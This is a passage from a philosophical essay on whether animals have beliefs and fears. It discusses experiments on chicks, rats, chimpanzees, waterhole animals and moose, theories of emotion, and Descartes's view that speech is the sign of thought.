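The result shows that an animal can head straight for what it wants regardless of whether this gets it there. It does not rule out that the chicks had beliefs about the cup, since people who trace a star while watching their hand in a mirror keep pushing the pencil the wrong way even though they know what mirrors do. The chicks were also at most two weeks old and had hardly walked anywhere else, so they tell us little about an adult cat. Still, shrinking from a towel may be like rushing towards a food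 cup. A frightened dog may move away from what frightens it whether or not that helps.

### Can an antelope pass?

In 1995 Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that Heyes and Dickinson's criteria take too little account of how animals evolved and how they live. For example, experimenters cannot make being caught by a lion pleasant for an antelope, or arrange for lions to chase only the antelopes that run. If these are the only tests of belief, nobody can show that the antelope has beliefs about lions, however well it deals with them.

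Allen and Bekoff also argued that no single experiment can refute a claim about what an animal believes, since we can always revise our other assumptions. For example, the chicks might have kept believing that approaching the cup would get them food because it did about a third of the time. They also thought that beliefs and desires don't have to lead to actions that make sense in light of them.

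Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, agreed that single experiments are not decisive. But they pointed out that people are tempted to say that even a sunflower turns towards the sun because of what it wants. Anyone who thinks beliefs are real has to say when we should *not* ascribe them.

The experimenters used one pigeon's behaviour to answer the argument that a pigeon keeps pecking because pecking sometimes seems to work. A small light had always come before food, so the pigeon pecked at it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The pecking died away, so food followed the light again, and the pecking came back. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the argument were right, getting food by not pecking should have helped the bird stop, but it made the bird start pecking again.

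This reply is strong for the pigeon and may partly cover the chicks too. When only the cup moved, each chick improved at first and then got worse because it began turning towards the food too early. But the reply doesn't help with the antelope. In that case, Heyes and Dickinson argued that evolution makes unthinking reactions look sensible in the conditions in which they evolved, so we can recognise thought only where those conditions no longer hold. They asked how else anyone could know whether a bee's "cognitive map" is about anything for the bee.

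They are right that success in the wild is not enough. However, their own work shows how easily an animal can fail a test for reasons other than lacking a belief or desire. Making rats thirsty instead of hungry ought to make them work harder for sugar water than for food pellets, but it changes what they do only if they have previously had both while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the rats were not acting on a desire. Passing these tests is therefore much better evidence for a belief than failing them is against one. We can't tell just by watching the antelope run whether its flight involves thought or is as unthinking as a chick's approach.

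### How little is enough for an inference?

An associationist can accept that the rats passed the test. The lever might make a rat think of pellets, and that thought might bring back the nausea and stop the rat from pressing. Dickinson himself has worked on associative theories of this kind. On such a theory, several associations together produce the rat's behavior, and it is not clear that the rat has inferred anything.

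The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in a 2019 paper, *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds*, that this contrast is too sharp. He thinks a practical inference is basically a judgement about what kind of situation one is in, for example one in which pressing gets something good. An animal can make such a judgement because the situation resembles others it has known. The judgement is rational only if it responds to how the animal itself represents its reasons for acting and relies on resemblances that matter in the animal's surroundings. Buckner also looks for signs that the animal has some control over the judgement, such as holding back because it is unsure.

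On this view, the rats that pressed less after their illness, unlike those with long training, are good candidates for a very simple inference, because what they did depended on how they now represented the pellets. The chicks relied on the setup's resemblance to almost everywhere else, where going towards food gets a chick fed, and most of them could not stop when this no longer worked. Judging by resemblance is still far from working out something new, which the next experiments test for.

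#### Seeing and doing

Rain makes the street wet and also makes people put up umbrellas. Someone who sees a wet street can therefore expect umbrellas, but not if they have just wet it themselves with a bucket of water, since wet streets and umbrellas go together only because rain causes both.

In 2006 Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues reported that rats distinguish between a tone they produce and one they only hear. The rats learned that a light came before a tone on some trials and before food on others. If they thought the light caused both, hearing the tone should have made them suspect that the light had come on and that there was food. The researchers then gave them a new lever. For some rats, pressing it produced the tone, while others heard the tone regardless of what they did. Rats that had produced the tone looked for food less often than rats that had only heard it. When a sound had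 come directly before food in training, whether the rats had produced it made no such difference.

If this is right, the rats were doing more than judging by resemblance, since the tone was the same either way. But a rat that has just pressed a lever is standing at the lever, and this may keep it from putting its nose into the food tray. Dominic Dwyer, Jo Starns and Robert Honey argued in 2009 that this competition between pressing the lever and checking the tray explains the result. Blaisdell's group could reply that the rats that had learned the sound came directly before food also had to leave the lever. But those rats probably expected food more strongly, and so had more reason to get to the tray quickly. In 2012 Munir Gunes Kutlu and Nestor Schmajuk also showed that a model of classical conditioning can reproduce the difference between seeing and doing. The experiment is ingenious, but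 it's hard to conclude much from it.

#### Rats and added causes

Also in 2006, Tom Beckers and colleagues tested whether blocking in rats depends on reasoning, much as they had tested people the year before. They first used other cues to teach some rats that two causes together had no worse an effect than one. Those rats then showed less blocking, as people had.

Mark Haselgrove replied in 2010 that the Rescorla-Wagner rule can produce this pattern without any reasoning. The cues in the experiment shared some features, so what the rats learned about the earlier cues could carry over to the later ones. In 2016 a group that included Beckers reported 15 experiments in which rodents failed to show blocking. Too many laboratories have found blocking for it to be an illusion, but if researchers can't predict when it will appear, a modest change in its size is poor evidence that rats reason about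 causes.

### Ruling things out

According to an ancient story about the philosopher Chrysippus, a dog tracking its prey reaches a three-way fork in the road. It sniffs at two of the roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. It seems to have reasoned that the prey went one of three ways, and not the first or the second. This matters because either-or thoughts seem difficult to put on a map.

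Choosing by exclusion is easy to test but hard to interpret. If an experimenter hides a grape in one of two cups and shows that the left cup is empty, most apes and many other animals choose the other cup. They may simply be avoiding the empty cup, without inferring that the grape is in the one they choose.

Researchers have used four cups in two pairs, with a treat hidden in one cup of each pair. When the experimenter shows that one cup is empty, an animal that merely avoids that cup should choose equally among the other three, but an animal that works out where a treat must be should choose the empty cup's partner, the only cup certain to contain one. Irene Pepperberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that a grey parrot called Griffin usually chose the partner. Stephen Ferrigno, Yiyun Huang and Jessica Cantlon reported in 2021 that baboons also preferred it.

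Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, improved the test in another way. After a chimpanzee chose one of two cups, the researchers offered to exchange its choice for a smaller but certain reward. Chimpanzees accepted more often if they had not seen where the food went, so they seemed to treat a guess differently from something they had seen. When they learned what was in the cup they had not chosen, they adjusted their decisions accordingly.

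In these experiments, animals come to expect food in a place where they have perceived no sign of it, and resemblance to past situations does not easily explain this. But they may do this without a thought of the form "A or B". The philosopher Michael Rescorla has suggested that Chrysippus's dog could have a map with a degree of confidence attached to each road. As confidence in two of the roads falls, confidence in the third has to rise. Likewise, Griffin might start half confident in each cup of a pair and end up certain of one. He would still have to treat the two cups as connected, so that evidence against one raised his confidence in the other. Connecting possibilities in this way is part of what "or" does in a sentence, though far from all of it.

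### Chimpanzees that change their minds

The strongest recent evidence that animals revise their beliefs comes from chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, gave them conflicting clues about where food was. In each experiment, a chimpanzee got a clue, chose a box, got another clue and could then choose again.

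Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) describes the procedure of the first two experiments. In the first, the weak clue was a rattle from one box, and the strong clue was a view into the other box through a pane of glass. In the second, the weak clue was traces of food behind a box, and a rattle was now the strong clue. Some trials ended after one clue and one choice, so the chimpanzees never knew whether their first choice would count. They changed their minds more often when the weak clue came first than when the strong one did.

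A rational model predicts that the order in which a chimpanzee receives two pieces of evidence won't affect its final choice. Suppose that a rattle makes it three times as likely that the food is in the left box as in the right one, and that a glimpse of food on the right favours the right box by 20 to 1. A chimpanzee that hears the rattle first should choose the left box at odds of 3 to 1, then switch after the glimpse, which changes the odds to 20 to 3 for the right box. If the glimpse comes first, it should choose the right box at odds of 20 to 1 and stay with it after the rattle, which lowers the odds only to 20 to 3.

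Several simpler rules would give a different result. A chimpanzee that always stuck to its first choice, or followed the latest clue, would do so whether the stronger or weaker clue came first. A rule of following the rattle also fails, because the rattle was the weaker clue in one experiment and the stronger in the other. However, a chimpanzee that preferred sights to sounds and sounds to crumbs would pass both experiments without weighing the evidence.

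#### Harder tests

The other three experiments make this explanation less likely. In the third, according to ScienceAlert, the researchers added a box with no clue and then took away the box with the strong clue. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue over the one with none, so they had not discarded the weak clue when they heard a better one.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers either rattled the same piece of food twice or let the chimpanzee hear a second piece drop into the box. The second piece persuaded the chimpanzees more than the repeated rattle. This could mean that chimpanzees can tell new evidence from old, as the researchers think, but a chimpanzee that has heard two pieces go in may simply expect more food.

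The fifth experiment tested what happens when a clue turns out to be worthless. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a version with 22 chimpanzees. After a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, the experimenter took out either a stone or a leaf. Both are useless to a chimpanzee, but the leaf could not have made the noise. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed a screen that was either clear or had a picture of an apple stuck to it. The chimpanzees switched boxes more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen, and the effect was about the same in both versions.

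The stone test is the more convincing of the two. After seeing that the apple was a picture, a chimpanzee might switch because it no longer saw any food, whereas it could presumably still see some through the clear screen. The stone explained the noise without giving the chimpanzee any information about the other box or removing anything it could see.

Each experiment tested only 15 to 23 chimpanzees, according to Nautilus. IFLScience reports that they made the rational choice two to three times as often as the other one, or 67 to 75 per cent of the time. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* says they "almost always" chose the box the model predicted, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. In a further experiment described in the conference abstract, chimpanzees were more likely to give way to a competitor when only the competitor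 had good evidence than when only they did, but this result only just reached statistical significance.

#### Did they think about their reasons?

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees evaluated their evidence "metacognitively", meaning by thinking about their own thinking. The results with the stone are not enough to establish this. A chimpanzee that hears a rattle may think there is food in the box, and when it sees the stone, it may think the stone made the noise. Both thoughts are about the box. The chimpanzee need not also think "I believed there was food because of the noise, and that was a bad reason", just as Tinklepaugh's monkey could search for its banana without thinking that it had been wrong.

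The experiment also does not show that the chimpanzees think in propositions. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved, told Scientific American that he was agnostic about the form of their thoughts, and that they may think mainly in pictures. But in Buckner's terms, the chimpanzees come closer to inference than the rats at the lever do. They remember a clue they have not acted on and stop relying on one when they find out where it came from, a kind of control the chicks did not have.

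Dogs have done less well on a related test. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey and colleagues let dogs, pigs and two-year-old children watch two people point to where a reward might be. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* explains that one person was always right and the other only half the time. When both people then used a new signal, neither the animals nor the children trusted the unreliable person less than the reliable one. But the test required them to remember how reliable each person had been and apply that to an unfamiliar signal, which demands much more than noticing that a stone made a noise. Most people would also say that two-year-olds have beliefs, so failing the test can't show that dogs have none.

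### Testing the dog

We could give the dog four tests of its own. Ideally, we would test several dogs, and the person fetching the towel would not know what each dog had learned, to avoid cueing them unintentionally as von Osten did with Clever Hans.

The simplest experiment is to change how much the dog likes baths. Its owner gives it warm baths with plenty of chicken and no towel in sight, until it gets into the tub by choice. Then she brings out the towel and watches the dog's first reaction.

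To test whether a dog knows what hiding achieves, an experimenter needs two actions and two things the dog dislikes. Suppose a bell always comes before a bath and a nail-clipping. A dog that goes under the bed skips the bath, and a dog that goes to the mat in the hall skips the clipping. There is time for only one. Without ringing the bell, the experimenter then makes baths pleasant for some dogs and nail-clipping pleasant for others. When the bell rings again, it still signals both events whichever way a dog goes, so a general feeling of dread can't explain why a dog that now likes baths would prefer the mat to the bed.

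She could also reverse the effect of hiding, as Hershberger reversed the effect of walking. When the towel comes out, she gives the dog a bath only if it hides. She may have to coax it to stay in the room a few times so that it can find out that staying prevents the bath. If fear of the towel drives the hiding, the dog will keep hiding, because every time it hides, a bath follows the towel and maintains the fear.

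The last test is modeled on the stone example. The dog hears water running in the bathroom and retreats under the bed. Its owner then opens the bathroom door to show the dog her phone, which is playing a recording of running water. On other days, she opens the door to show the tap running and the phone lying silent. Before the test, the dog should have heard the phone make various noises elsewhere, but never the sound of running water.

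| What changes | What the dog does | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Baths become pleasant. | It still hides from the towel. | The hiding is probably a habit. |
| Baths become pleasant. | It stops hiding. | The hiding depended on how it felt about baths, but a link from towel to bath could explain this. |
| Baths become pleasant, and the bell rings. | It goes to the mat instead of the bed. | It has learned what each action prevents and uses this to choose. |
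| Baths become pleasant, and the bell rings. | It chooses as it did before. | It may be acting out of habit, or may never have learned which action prevents what. |
| Hiding now leads to a bath. | It learns to stay in the room. | It acts on what hiding brings about. |
| Hiding now leads to a bath. | It goes on hiding. | The towel makes it hide, whatever hiding does. |
| The sound of water turns out to come from the phone. | It comes out, but not on days when the tap is running. | It has stopped treating the sound as a sign of a bath because it has found another source for it. |
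| The sound of water turns out to come from the phone. | It comes out on both kinds of day, or on neither. | The open door distracts it, or it doesn't connect the phone with the sound. |

A dog that went to the mat and learned to stay in the room would satisfy both of Heyes and Dickinson's conditions, and it would be unreasonable to insist that it hides only from habit. The phone test tests for the other belief, that a bath is coming, and a dog could pass it without knowing that hiding does any good. It would be best for the owner to run all four tests early, while the dog has had only a few baths. If dogs are like Adams's rats, a dog that first went under the bed to avoid a bath may, after several hundred baths, go there just because the towel is out.

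## Is an animal's fear a fear that something will happen?

A dog that hides from the bath towel out of habit may not be afraid, just as most people fasten a seat belt without thinking of a crash. But a dog that trembles under the bed seems to be doing more than expecting a bath, because its owner expects the bath too and doesn't tremble.

Someone who fears an event regards it as bad, wants to prevent or escape it, and usually feels something unpleasant. But they need not believe that it will happen. A woman waiting for a test result may fear that she has cancer while thinking that she probably doesn't. So a dog could fear that a bath is coming without quite believing it, as long as it treated a bath as a real possibility. Rowlands and Monsó, in *Animals as Reflexive Thinkers*, hold that an emotion contains everything a belief contains and more. That is too strong if it means that people believe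 whatever they fear, but a fear that something will happen does have a content that can be true or false.

### The thought that something is dangerous

According to the judgement theory of emotion, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum has defended, to fear something is at least partly to judge that it is dangerous. The theory explains why a man stops being afraid of a snarling dog when he notices that it is behind a fence, and why a fear, unlike a headache, can be unreasonable.

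Rowlands and Monsó accept that emotions involve judgements, and they explain why this makes it hard to see how animals could have emotions. Suppose a little dog fears a big dog. Its fear involves a factual judgement, perhaps that the big dog is coming closer, and an evaluative one, that the big dog is worth fearing. Many things frighten us that are not worth fearing, so to make the evaluative judgement, the little dog would apparently need the idea that some fears are warranted and others are not. Few people would credit a dog or a frightened toddler with that idea.

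Rowlands and Monsó reply that the dog doesn't have to make this judgement, because its fear can "track" it. They distinguish two ways an emotion can go wrong. If the dog hides from the towel on a day when the towel is for the dishes, its fear is *misplaced*, because no bath is coming. If a bath is coming but will be warm and harmless, its fear is *misguided*, because the bath is not worth fearing. Whenever a fear is not misguided, it must be true that its object is worth fearing, and in this sense the fear tracks that truth, even if the dog could never think it.

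Rowlands and Monsó explain other emotions in the same way. In a well-known experiment, a capuchin monkey received cucumber for a task while its neighbour received grapes, which capuchins much prefer, and eventually it threw the cucumber at the researcher. Any indignation it felt would have been misplaced if the neighbour had in fact received cucumber too, and misguided if the monkey had not done the task. Rowlands and Monsó think the monkey could be indignant without being able to judge that anyone had wronged it.

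This removes an unreasonable demand on the dog, but tracking requires too little to show much about what is going on inside it. When a working smoke alarm goes off, there is something worth getting away from. The alarm tracks that truth as well as the dog does, but it isn't afraid. Tracking can explain when an animal's fear is appropriate, but not what makes its state one of fear. Rowlands and Monsó regard what a dog actually thinks as a question for research, so we still have to find out whether the dog under the bed represents a bath.

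### Seeing danger

Other philosophers compare fear to perception. Two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. Similarly, the big dog may look dangerous to the little dog without the little dog judging that it is. An animal can see that something is moving fast without having a concept of speed, and perhaps it can see danger without having a concept of danger. The animal's fear can still be wrong, because a harmless dog can look dangerous.

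However, a thing is dangerous because of what it might do, not because of its colour or shape. Nothing about the look of a towel suggests a bath to a dog that has never had one, so the dog has to learn to see the towel as a threat. The perceptual theory doesn't settle whether the dog then represents a bath or whether the towel merely looks nasty to it. The theory is therefore better at explaining how an animal can be afraid *of* something than how it can fear *that* something will happen.

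The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that some representations describe the world and direct behaviour at the same time. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen's food call, for example, means both that there is food here and that her chicks should come and eat it. A chick doesn't need to form a belief about food, consult its desires and work out what to do. Millikan thinks such representations are more primitive than beliefs, which only describe, and desires, which only direct.

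An antelope's fear could be a state of this kind, meaning roughly "danger there, get away". It would be mistaken if the lion turned out to be a log. But anyone who knew the antelope was in this state could predict that it would run, and Starzak and Newen's example of Harry and the sunshine suggested that knowing what someone believes isn't enough to predict what they will do. A man who fears that his shares will fall might sell them, buy others to spread the risk, or lie awake and do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. If the antelope's fear only ever makes it run, the fear has content but is still some way from being a propositional attitude like his.

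### Fear on a glass walkway

People's fears do not always work like the shareholder's either. The philosopher Tamar Gendler discusses visitors to the Skywalk, a high glass platform. Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, describes a visitor who sincerely says the platform is safe, and would bet on it, but still steps onto it hesitantly.

Gendler attributes the hesitation to what she calls an alief, an innate or habitual tendency to respond to how things appear. The visitor's alief has the content "long way down! dangerous! get off!", which combines a representation, a feeling and an urge to act. These are linked by association, so seeing the drop triggers the feeling and the urge whatever the visitor believes. Unlike a belief, which should change as soon as the evidence does, an alief changes only gradually, as habits do. Gendler thinks that animals have aliefs, but that beliefs require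 more advanced thinking. On her view, we might describe the dog's reaction as "towel! horrible! hide!", which doesn't include the bath.

Albahari accepts that aliefs exist but doubts that they explain every case. Some visitors with a phobia agree that the platform is safe but refuse to step on it. Albahari thinks these visitors have contradictory beliefs, because they feel and act like someone who believes the platform is dangerous. In Albahari's view, the hesitant visitor has only one belief and an alief that conflicts with it. Schwitzgebel would say that neither visitor simply believes or disbelieves that the platform is safe.

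Albahari also argues that animals have beliefs as well as aliefs. A frog that snaps at a small metal pellet has made a mistake. But an alief responds only to appearances, and the pellet did look like food, so the mistake must belong to another state, one whose function is to be accurate. Albahari holds that having this function makes a state a belief. The argument shows that the frog has a state that can be wrong, but a car's fuel gauge can be wrong too, so this seems a poor reason to say that frogs have beliefs.

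The hesitant visitor seems to be afraid of the drop without fearing that anything in particular will happen. A defender of the judgement theory might reply that she fears that the glass will break even though she believes it won't, just as the woman waiting for her result fears cancer while thinking it unlikely. But the woman treats cancer as a real possibility and might pay for a second test, while the visitor wouldn't pay anything to have an engineer check the glass.

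If so, some human fear is not propositional, and we shouldn't be surprised if some animal fear isn't either. Human fears also aren't always more sophisticated than animal fears. If a dog came out from under the bed on discovering that the sound of running water was only a recording, its fear would be more responsive to evidence than the visitor's is.

### Voices at the waterhole

Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues (2023), in *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna*, measured what frightens wild animals by setting up a camera and a speaker at each of 21 waterholes in the Greater Kruger National Park for six weeks of the dry season. When an animal triggered the camera, the speaker played ten seconds of lions snarling and growling, people talking calmly in local languages, dogs barking, gunshots, or birds as a harmless comparison. The speakers played all the sounds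 at the same volume. The researchers collected 4,238 trials and scored the videos with the sound off so that they did not know what the animals had heard.

Animals were twice as likely to run from human voices as from lions, and they left the waterhole in about 40 per cent less time. Of the 19 kinds of animal in the analysis, 18 ran more often or left sooner when they heard people. Two antelopes, impala and kudu, did both. Barking and gunshots frightened the animals no more than lions did, although hunters in the region use dogs and guns.

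Elephants, which as adults can fight off lions but not people with guns, reacted differently. They ran more often when they heard lions than when they heard people, but usually they stopped after a few metres or came back. Several times they bunched together or charged the speaker and attacked it. They never did this when they heard people, but left the waterhole quickly.

The researchers used at least eight recordings of each kind of sound, so the animals were not just reacting to something peculiar to one recording. The elephants' responses are the best evidence that an animal recognised a particular kind of threat. They attacked when they heard lions and withdrew when they heard people, which a general state of alarm would not explain. But each sound could have triggered its own response without the elephants expecting anything.

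The experiment does not show that the animals had learned any of this, because Zanette and colleagues did not follow individuals over time. An impala might run from voices because it has met hunters, because it grew up among impala that ran, or because impala that ran from people left more offspring. We can't tell from how fast it leaves the waterhole which explanation is right, or whether the impala thinks that anyone is about to attack.

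### Moose that lost their calves

Studies of moose give better evidence of learning. Wolves and grizzly bears began returning to the area around southern Yellowstone after an absence of about 50 years, so few of the moose there had any experience of them. *Recolonizing carnivores and naive prey* (Berger, Swenson and Persson, 2001) compared how moose responded to signs of predators in places with different histories of predation.

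*Yellowstone Moose Have Lost Some Spring in Their Step* (Wildlife Conservation Society, 2001) reports that researchers exposed moose to wolf howls, coyote calls, and the scents of wolves and grizzlies. Moose in places without predators were six times less likely to recognise these signs than moose in Alaska, which often stopped feeding or took an aggressive posture. But in the Jackson Hole area of Wyoming, mothers whose calves had died in wolf attacks became five times more sensitive to wolf calls.

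Moose may also respond to less direct signs of danger. The Geophysical Institute's *Of Moose, Ravens, and Memories of Sharp Teeth* describes how Joel Berger played raven calls to moose in Alaska and Wyoming. The Alaskan moose, especially those in Denali, raised their heads and pricked up their ears, but those in Wyoming rarely looked up. Ravens are no danger to an adult moose, but they feed on what wolves kill and may even lead wolves to prey. Moose on Alaska's Kalgin Island, which has no wolves or bears, also took little notice. People had brought moose to the island only 40 years earlier, so the reaction probably depends on living with predators and isn't simply inherited by all Alaskan moose. Still, we can't work out what any one moose has learned by comparing populations.

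The mothers' change is stronger evidence, because it followed an event in their own lives. It is not conclusive, since mothers that lose calves to wolves may also live where there are more wolves to hear. Even if they learned from the loss, we don't know whether a howl makes a mother expect another attack or alarms her without bringing any attack to mind. Rizley and Rescorla found that laboratory rats can learn in either way.

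Researchers in Sweden have found changes in moose behaviour that last much longer than a reaction to a sound. *Naivety dies with the calf* (Graf, Thurfjell and colleagues, 2024) tracked 51 female moose with GPS collars in areas where large predators have almost disappeared and hunters cause most deaths. Swedish rules require hunters to shoot a calf before its mother, so mothers often survive to the next season. Females that had lost a calf to hunters stayed closer to forest and farther from houses the next season than females that hadn't. They also went closer to roads at night, when nobody hunts. *Bear in mind!* (Dijkgraaf, Stenbacka and colleagues, 2024) followed 79 females and found that those that had lost a calf were less faithful to their previous calving site the next year.

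Graf and colleagues interpret their results as potential learning. That is reasonable, though females in heavily hunted places might lose more calves and also keep farther from people for other reasons. If the moose did learn, a simple association between a sound and running could not explain their behavior, because they chose safer places when there may have been no hunter to hear. But an animal can come to dislike a place where something bad happened without thinking that it will happen again.

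In a later study by Berger, according to Live Science, prey largely ignored the calls of howler monkeys, which sound like howling wolves. This suggests that animals that fear wolves can tell a wolf from something that merely sounds like one. However, *Behavioral response of naïve and non-naïve deer to wolf urine* describes an experiment in which wolf urine made no difference to red deer in either the Netherlands, where there were no wolves, or Poland, where there were. If we had tested the Polish deer only with urine, we might have wrongly concluded that they didn't fear wolves.

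### Defensive circuits and felt fear

These biologists call an animal afraid if it runs, watches or keeps away. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks this is a mistake. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022), he explains that people and other mammals have inherited a "defensive survival circuit" that detects threats and starts the body's response to them. He thinks the ability to detect and respond to threats may be older than nervous systems, and perhaps as old as life. Fear itself, in his view, is a conscious experience that depends on cognitive circuits in the cortex.

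LeDoux used to write about a "fear system", but according to *Understanding Emotions* he later decided that the term was a mistake. He now recommends that researchers say "threat-elicited defense responses" when they describe animals that cannot tell us what they feel. One of his reasons is that people's reports of fear do not always match what their bodies do.

Michael Fanselow, who also studies how rats respond to threats, rejects this restriction. *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals*, a 2025 review, quotes his definition of fear as "the activation of the defensive behavioral system" that produces an animal's reactions to a threat, including bodily changes, movements and feelings. On this definition, a fleeing antelope is afraid if that system is making it flee, and the feeling is only one part of its fear.

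Jaak Panksepp took a third position, arguing that ancient systems deep in the brain produce both the feeling of fear and the behaviour, in rats as in people. But according to *Bridging the Gap*, he thought we cannot know what the experience is like for other mammals.

The dispute is partly about the word "fear". According to *Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"*, many researchers assumed that it meant a physiological state of the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, but used it in its everyday sense when they discussed anxious patients. Journalists and the public naturally thought these researchers had found where the feeling of fear comes from.

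There is still disagreement about whether creatures without language can feel fear. In a recent book, LeDoux argues that we can feel aroused without words for emotions, but that words are "required to feel the emotion named by the label". *The Four Realms of Existence*, a 2026 review of the book, points out that this would mean animals and infants cannot feel fear. That is hard to accept of a one-year-old screaming at a large dog. LeDoux could reply that the child feels something other than fear. If so, the child's distress may still be as bad as fear, and so may an antelope's.

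*My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* (2022) concludes that most researchers agree that animals have internal states that produce useful responses but disagree about whether animals are conscious of them. The 2025 review avoids taking sides on consciousness by treating fear as an "intervening variable", something researchers infer because it helps connect a range of threats with a range of reactions.

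This does not settle whether an animal fears *that* something will happen. When Rescorla gave rats stronger shocks without the cue, the cue later frightened them more. Fanselow can say that the rats' fear depended on what they had learned about the shock, and LeDoux can say that their defensive response did. The two researchers could agree on what the rats represented and still disagree about whether the rats felt afraid.

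LeDoux thinks people feel afraid because they interpret their situation as dangerous, and the thought that one is in danger has propositional content. His view is therefore close to the judgement theory. The visitor on the glass walkway is a difficulty for both, since she feels afraid while thinking that she is safe. LeDoux might answer that she briefly thinks she is in danger, or that knowing heights are dangerous in general is enough to make her afraid.

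### What the antelope fears

We can confidently say that the antelope is afraid of the lion if we use "afraid" in Fanselow's sense or treat fear as an intervening variable. Whether it feels afraid is less certain, though the waterhole experiment gives us no reason to doubt that it does. We can also say that impala fear people more than lions, if we mean that they defend themselves more strongly against people.

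The claim that the antelope fears that the lion will attack is harder to justify. Its fear would have to depend on what it expects the lion to do, and playing growls to impala can't show whether it does. A moose that has lost a calf is a better candidate, because her fear of howls may come from an attack that she remembers. Nothing in these studies suggests that an antelope fears that it will die.

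In a more informative experiment, a herd of impala would watch some lions walk into an enclosure and see the gate close behind them. Later, while drinking, the impala would hear growls from inside it. If they kept drinking, but ran from the same growls when these came from open ground, their fear would seem to depend on whether the lions could reach them. The impala should never have heard lions in that enclosure before, or they might just have learned that growls from there are harmless. Without such evidence, "it is afraid of the lion" is the safer description, and "it fears that the lion will attack" is a guess, though a better one for an old antelope that has survived several chases than for a calf running from its first lion.

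## Is verbal report the only reliable evidence of belief?

Someone may accept that an animal's behaviour is evidence of some belief and still argue that only speech can show which belief it is. Experimenters can't ask an antelope what it is afraid of, so they infer an animal's expectations from where it runs, how long it waits or which box it chooses, and each result fits several descriptions. Suppose a dog hides under the bed when it hears running water, then comes out once it finds that the sound came from a phone. It may have thought that a bath was coming, that its owner was about to grab it, or only that the noise meant something unpleasant. Another experiment could rule out one of these, but others would remain. A child hiding under the same bed could tell us that she thought it was bath time.

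The claim that verbal report is the only reliable evidence of belief is about evidence, and it is much weaker than Davidson's claim that creatures without language have no beliefs. A person who accepts it could still think that dogs have all sorts of beliefs that we will never discover.

### Descartes's letter to More

In a 1649 letter, collected in *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013), Descartes answered objections from the English philosopher Henry More. According to the University of Cambridge, one of these objections was to his denial that animals have souls. Descartes thought he could explain everything that dogs and foxes do, however cunning, by the structure of their bodies. He noted that people's bodies also make complicated movements without any thought, for example in convulsions. He concluded that nobody can prove that animals think, but also that nobody can prove that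 they don't, "since the human mind doesn't reach into their hearts".

In a letter to Henry More, Descartes considered it more probable that animals don't think, mainly because none had ever been known to use real speech, which he called "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body". By real speech he meant using sounds or gestures to indicate something that has to do with thought alone and not with a natural impulse such as anger, fear or hunger. Deaf people who sign therefore count as speaking. Descartes didn't think trained birds do, and in an earlier letter he gave the example of a magpie that says good day to its mistress because she has always given it a titbit for doing so. In his view, the words express only the bird's hope of eating. He would presumably have said the same about a dog that had learned to press a button that plays the word "walk".

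A sign can be reliable without being certain, as smoke is of fire, and a dog's behavior could be a reliable sign of thought in the same way. The absence of speech is evidence against thought only if we would expect a thinking animal to speak. Descartes did expect this, because all human beings use speech, even those who are stupid or have no tongue. But that shows only that human beings don't need much intelligence to speak. Speech may also require something other than intelligence, which a thinking animal could lack.

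### What speech does better

Some beliefs rarely affect what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an American who never travels and believes that there is at least one church in Nice. We could watch her for years without finding this out, but she would tell us at once if we asked. If a dog had beliefs that so rarely affected what it did, we would have no way to discover them.

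Speech also makes distinctions that behaviour often leaves unclear. A person can say "I had a bath on Tuesday" or "I'm having a bath on Tuesday", but a dog that shies away from the bathroom door could be remembering a bath or expecting one. A dog asleep on the rug may think that there will be no bath today, or it may have no opinion about baths. Conditioning can help here, because a dog that relaxes at a signal that no bath is coming has learned something about the absence of baths. General beliefs are even harder to identify from behaviour. Even with no bath in sight, a child can say that baths are always too hot, whereas a dog that tests the water with its paw before every bath may each time expect only that bath to be too hot.

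Asking is also quick. An interviewer can ask fifty questions in the time it takes to train a rat to press a lever.

All this makes speech the best evidence for many beliefs. But the same words can also express different beliefs. Suppose a woman tells her husband on the phone that a bath is coming at four. If she then clears the hallway and measures the bathroom door, she means that someone is delivering a tub. If she gets out a towel and calls the dog, she means that the dog is getting a bath. Her husband could ask which she means, but he would have to interpret her answer too, and eventually rely on what he knows about her and what she is doing.

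### The reasons people give

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people know much less than they think about why they do things. In their best-known example, which Jenson (2015) discusses in *The Belief Illusion*, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it could have made a difference.

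Another of their experiments bears more directly on association. They had 81 students memorise word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and then asked them questions such as to name a detergent. Across eight such questions, memorising a related pair doubled how often students gave the associated answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. A student who had named Tide would say that it was the best-known detergent, or that his mother used it.

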